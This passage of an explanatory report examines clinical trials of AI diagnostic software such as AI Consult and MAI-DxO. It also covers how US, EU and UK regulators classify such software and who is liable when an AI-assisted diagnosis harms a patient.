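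The low failure rate also made a benefit hard to detect. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. epocrates suggests that future trials may have to measure the quality of care instead of events such as deaths. That would be cheaper but wouldn't answer this trial's question. A trial limited to patients at higher risk, such as people with chest pain or very young children with a fever, would need fewer participants because a larger share of them would come to harm.

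Independent reviewers attributed none of the trial's six deaths or 27 hospital admissions to the software, but Agweyu and colleagues say the trial was too small to rule out rare harm. Experts who reviewed 1,000 of the software's red-alert outputs judged 92% safe and appropriate and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

Clinicians fully followed 19.5% of these outputs and partly followed another 57.3%. The experts thought the clinician's decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 72% of cases. Ignoring good advice seems to have been a more common mistake in these clinics than accepting wrong advice, which was the main worry in the experiments on written cases. Perhaps this is because a clinician with a queue of patients has less time to act on advice than a volunteer in an experiment.

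The results may not apply elsewhere. Penda already audited its clinicians' work, which left less room for improvement than there might be in a rural or public clinic. The software also ran on GPT-4o, which is now far behind the best models. A newer model might give better advice, but that would not by itself get clinicians to follow it.

### The planned hospital study of MAI-DxO

MAI-DxO comes closer than AI Consult to carrying out the whole diagnostic cycle, but it has been tested only on case records. Microsoft plans to study it with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess. Inc. Russia reports that patients will receive their normal care, from triage to discharge, while those who consent also get recommendations from MAI-DxO. The researchers will compare these recommendations with the doctors' decisions. Reports from October 2026 still describe the study as a plan. Mustafa Suleyman, the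 head of Microsoft AI, nevertheless expects major deployments in 2027, according to *Microsoft says its AI shows ‘higher diagnostic accuracy’ than doctors in tests* (2026).

The table compares what this study is due to measure with what the others measured.

| Study | Main measurements | Did it compare patients' health with and without AI? |
|---|---|---|
| AMIE in Boston | Safety stops, ratings, match with the final diagnosis | No |
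| Cedars-Sinai | Agreement with physicians, ratings | No |
| Penda, first study | Errors that physicians found in the notes | Yes, by asking in a follow-up call whether patients felt better |
| Penda, randomised trial | Treatment failure within 14 days | Yes |
| MAI-DxO (planned) | Agreement with doctors' decisions | Not in the announced plan |

Measuring agreement with doctors is a reasonable first step because it exposes no one to an untested system's decisions, but it can't show who was right when the system and the doctors disagree. Suppose MAI-DxO recommends scanning a patient's aorta and the doctors decide against it. The researchers would have to follow the patient long enough to see whether a torn aorta was found. They would also need to record whether the doctors saw the recommendation before deciding, which is unclear in the Cedars-Sinai study.

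## What do regulators require, and who is responsible for an error?

In the United States, a program that suggests diagnoses to a physician may not count as a medical device, but one that gives diagnoses to patients does. The European Union treats both as medical devices and will add duties under its AI Act in 2027 and 2028. When a wrong diagnosis harms a patient, responsibility depends mainly on the general law of negligence and defective products.

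### When is diagnostic software a medical device in the United States?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software for diagnosing disease. In 2016, Congress excluded software that advises health professionals if it meets four criteria. The table lists each criterion with the FDA's interpretation from its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, issued on January 29, 2026.

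| Criterion in the statute | The FDA's interpretation |
|---|---|
| The software does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from medical equipment | It may use a radiologist's written report or a single blood pressure reading, but not the scan itself or an ECG trace |
| It displays or analyses medical information | Symptoms, test results, guidelines and published studies all qualify |
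| It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional | It may offer a ranked list of diagnoses or tests, but may not replace or direct the professional's judgement |
| The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation | She must be able to decide without relying mainly on the software |

The criteria are law, but the FDA's interpretation of them is not binding. The government can still regulate excluded software if it finds that the software is reasonably likely to cause serious harm.

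Independent review is the hardest criterion for a language model to meet. The FDA recommends that developers state which patients and professionals the software is for, what findings it needs, how it works and how well it performed in validation studies. For each patient, the software should display the relevant findings and point out any that are missing. Software for urgent decisions fails this criterion because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA bases this partly on automation bias, which it says includes errors of omission, such as a clinician failing to act because nothing prompted her.

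In one of the FDA's examples, a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails partly because the professional cannot find out which key variables influenced the recommendation. A language model can always name some variables, but they may not be the ones that influenced its recommendation, and the FDA does not describe a way to check. The criterion also depends on whether a professional can review the advice. Developers don't have to show that professionals catch errors, although the FDA says some may need to run usability tests. The ability to review advice is a weak safeguard, because physicians in the trials often accepted planted errors.

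### Applying the criteria to two systems

The FDA does not intend to regulate a program that reads a patient's symptoms, vital signs and laboratory results and suggests a differential diagnosis to a physician, provided that the physician reviews and finalises the result. The agency gives almost exactly this example. The program may name a single disease if the alternatives are highly improbable, in which case the FDA exercises "enforcement discretion", meaning that it chooses not to enforce the device rules. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency's 2022 guidance was stricter about single answers and drew criticism.

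A program that lists explanations for months of tiredness could therefore reach clinics without FDA review, but the same program could be regulated for the man with chest pain. The FDA classes software as a device if it uses reported ECG findings and blood tests to identify possible heart attacks, because such software gives a specific diagnosis and supports an urgent decision. A developer might keep the program outside the rules by stating that it is not for emergencies, but a physician in a hurry could still use it in one.

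A system that questions patients itself is a device if it tells them what might be wrong, as AMIE did in Boston, because the exclusion covers only advice to professionals. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering whether adding "talk to your doctor" makes such advice less directive. A system that orders tests without a professional's approval also does more than make a recommendation.

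The developer could instead send the differential and suggested tests only to a physician, who would decide what to order. That part of the system might then qualify for the exclusion. But the system would determine which findings were collected for the physician to review. The FDA's advice to display missing information would help only if the software was already set up to check for a blood pressure reading from each arm.

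States decide who may practise medicine, so FDA authorisation does not license software to do so. Utah has set aside its prescribing law for a one-year pilot in which an AI program prescribes acne creams, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). A physician reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out and the next 400 patients' afterwards, then checks at least 10% each month. A diagnostic system could start with similar supervision, but 500 patients are too few to reveal rare, fatal errors, which are a much greater concern when diagnosing chest pain than when treating acne.

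### What the FDA is considering

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which includes language models. It proposes judging their risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a further idea, a "competency-based" assessment modelled on how physicians earn their credentials. Developers would test the software on benchmarks, then confirm the results in clinical settings. One option is "shadow deployment", in which the software runs alongside normal care without affecting it, much as Microsoft plans to do with MAI-DxO.

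The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Monitoring could catch errors too rare to appear in a trial, but only if someone traces what happened to the patients. For example, a clinic that sends a man with chest pain home may never learn that he died elsewhere of a torn aorta.

None of this is policy yet. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes itself as neither draft nor final guidance. Comments closed on October 19. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warned that formal policy could take months or years.

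### The European Union's two sets of rules

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no exclusion like the American one. Software that provides information for diagnostic decisions is in class IIa, the second-lowest of four risk classes, or higher. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. On a literal reading, a program that helps diagnose chest pain would be in class III, even if a physician reviews all its advice. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess any device in class IIa or higher before it goes on sale.

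The AI Act also applies. A medical device that uses AI is "high-risk" under the Act if it needs a notified body's assessment, so both systems in the American examples would normally count as high-risk.

The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems through amendments that took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the duties will apply to AI in regulated products, including medical devices, from August 2, 2028, a year later than before. For stand-alone high-risk systems, the date is December 2, 2027. The Act lists software for triaging emergency patients among these systems, so a program that decides who needs care first could face the earlier deadline. In the meantime, developers must still meet the device regulation's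 requirements for clinical evidence, risk management and monitoring after sale.

Once the high-risk duties apply, Article 14 will require developers to design systems that people can oversee. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop the system. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. The Act does not require a physician to approve every question or test, so a system could still conduct an interview alone.

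Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically, and developers and hospitals must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Patients often sue much later than that, so a hospital would be wise to keep the logs longer. The article does not require logs to include each version of the differential diagnosis or every test the system considered, although an investigator would need both to find out where a diagnosis went wrong.

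### The United Kingdom

The AI Act does not apply in Great Britain, where the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 still followed older EU directives at the end of 2025. Under those rules, some diagnostic software could remain in the lowest risk class, where manufacturers declare compliance themselves. In the EU, a notified body would have to assess the same software. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules. The British regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, set up a national commission in 2025 to recommend new rules for AI in healthcare.

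### Which systems have authorisation?

The FDA has not announced authorising any language-model system to question patients, choose tests and diagnose them. The closest product is UpDoc, which the agency cleared in December 2025. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, UpDoc manages medication for adults already diagnosed with type 2 diabetes. Patients talk to a language model, but it has no part in the riskiest decision, the insulin dose. A fixed algorithm calculates the dose under a plan set by the patient's own doctor, as Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* explains.

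In 2026, the FDA gave "breakthrough" status to two generative AI tools that draft chest X-ray reports for radiologists. This status is meant to speed up development and review, but it does not permit a company to sell the product, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

Patients can also encounter devices that the FDA has not authorised. In one pilot scheme, the agency does not enforce the requirement that selected products for managing chronic disease be authorised before sale. The first product selected is a Dexcom program that helps to screen for diabetes, and the FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated how well the selected devices work for these uses.

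Europe is harder to survey because many separate notified bodies issue the certificates. Symptom checkers such as Ada, which questions users and suggests possible diseases, have been on sale there as medical devices for years. So European law allows software to interview patients, but a symptom checker's certificate would not cover a system like MAI-DxO.

### When someone replaces the model

MAI-DxO can run on any language model, but its accuracy depends heavily on which one it uses. Switching to a model with higher overall accuracy can still make a system more dangerous. Suppose the old model correctly diagnoses 830 of 1,000 test cases, including 18 of 20 torn aortas, and the new one correctly diagnoses 870 cases but only 14 of the torn aortas. A developer who checked only overall accuracy would approve the change.

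In the United States, the maker of a cleared device normally needs a new clearance before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. It doesn't need one for changes covered by a predetermined change control plan (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The plan describes the intended changes, how the company will test them, and their likely benefits and risks, and the FDA reviews it along with the device. UpDoc has such a plan, and the FDA's clearance letter limits the exemption to changes consistent with it. A plan to accept any future model would probably be too vague, because nobody could specify in advance what might go wrong.

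Device manufacturers often rent a model from another company, which may update it without warning. Covington reports that the FDA holds the device manufacturer responsible for evaluating the finished product. The agency has asked how manufacturers could detect such updates, and whether model developers could voluntarily give the FDA confidential information for manufacturers to cite in their applications. The FDA also says that orchestration logic can change a device's behaviour, so rewriting Dr. Challenger's instructions could require testing too.

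If a program falls outside the device definition, its developer can replace the model without applying to the FDA. The new version must still meet the four criteria, but the FDA does not check this before release. A hospital's contract could require the developer to rerun an agreed set of cases on each new version before releasing it, with separate pass marks for the most dangerous diseases.

In the EU, a notified body must approve substantial changes to a device it has certified. The AI Act will also require a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the amended Act keeps a grace period that exempts high-risk systems already on the market from the high-risk duties until their design changes significantly. Replacing the language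 model could well count as such a change, which gives developers a reason to keep an outdated model.

### Who is liable?

A patient who sues a clinician for negligence must generally show that the care fell below an accepted standard and that this caused the harm. American courts compare the clinician with a reasonably careful one in the same position. English courts usually accept a decision that a responsible body of medical opinion supports, if it stands up to logical scrutiny. A hospital is normally liable for its employees' negligence and can also be liable for its own, for example if it chooses unsuitable equipment.

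Developers may be liable for a defective product or an inadequate warning, but American courts have not settled whether software alone counts as a product. FDA clearance of the kind UpDoc received does not generally protect a company from such claims under the Supreme Court's decision in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996). Full approval, which the highest-risk devices need, blocks many such claims under *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008).

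The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes clear that software, including AI, counts as a product, so patients don't have to prove that the developer was careless. It applies to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. Patients must still prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but a court can presume the defect or the link if it is likely and the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. Each country's own law still governs claims against clinicians.

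The table applies these general rules to the man with a torn aorta. The answers could differ between countries and between American states.

| What happened | Clinician | Hospital | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| She followed the program's wrong diagnosis of a heart attack | Liable if a careful colleague would have investigated further | Liable for an employee's negligence, and perhaps for poor training or too little time | Possibly liable if a defect or poor warning led to the advice |
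| She rejected its correct advice to scan the aorta | Liable if a careful colleague would have ordered the scan | Liable for an employee's negligence | Probably not liable |
| The program never requested the second blood pressure reading, and she did not notice | Liable if a careful colleague would have noticed | Perhaps liable for relying on interviews it had not checked | Possibly liable if the omission made the product defective |

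The program's advice does not itself set the standard of care, so following it is not a complete defence and rejecting it is not automatically negligent. But if the log shows that the program recommended a scan and the physician did not order one, she will have to explain why. Physicians may therefore order unnecessary tests to protect themselves.

Responsibility is least settled when the system never asks for a needed measurement, such as blood pressure in both arms. A patient would first have to discover that nobody took the reading, then show that it would have changed the treatment in time. A court might expect any competent physician to take it without being prompted, or might accept that she reasonably relied on the system's interview because the hospital had told her to use it. A contract between the hospital and the developer may also determine which of them pays.

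In October 2026, American provider groups asked the FDA to make developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). They argue that developers are best placed to evaluate their own tools. The FDA could demand more testing, but state courts would still decide most malpractice claims. *Artificial Intelligence and Liability in Medicine* (Maliha, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) discusses other options, including insurance and no-fault schemes that would compensate patients without deciding who was to blame. The European Commission proposed separate liability rules for AI in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025.

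The provider groups' argument is strongest for systems that conduct the interview. A physician can check a recommendation against the findings she has, but the developer decides how the system chooses its questions and can test thousands of interviews for omissions. The argument is weaker when a hospital uses the system on patients it was not designed for, or gives its physicians no time to examine patients themselves.
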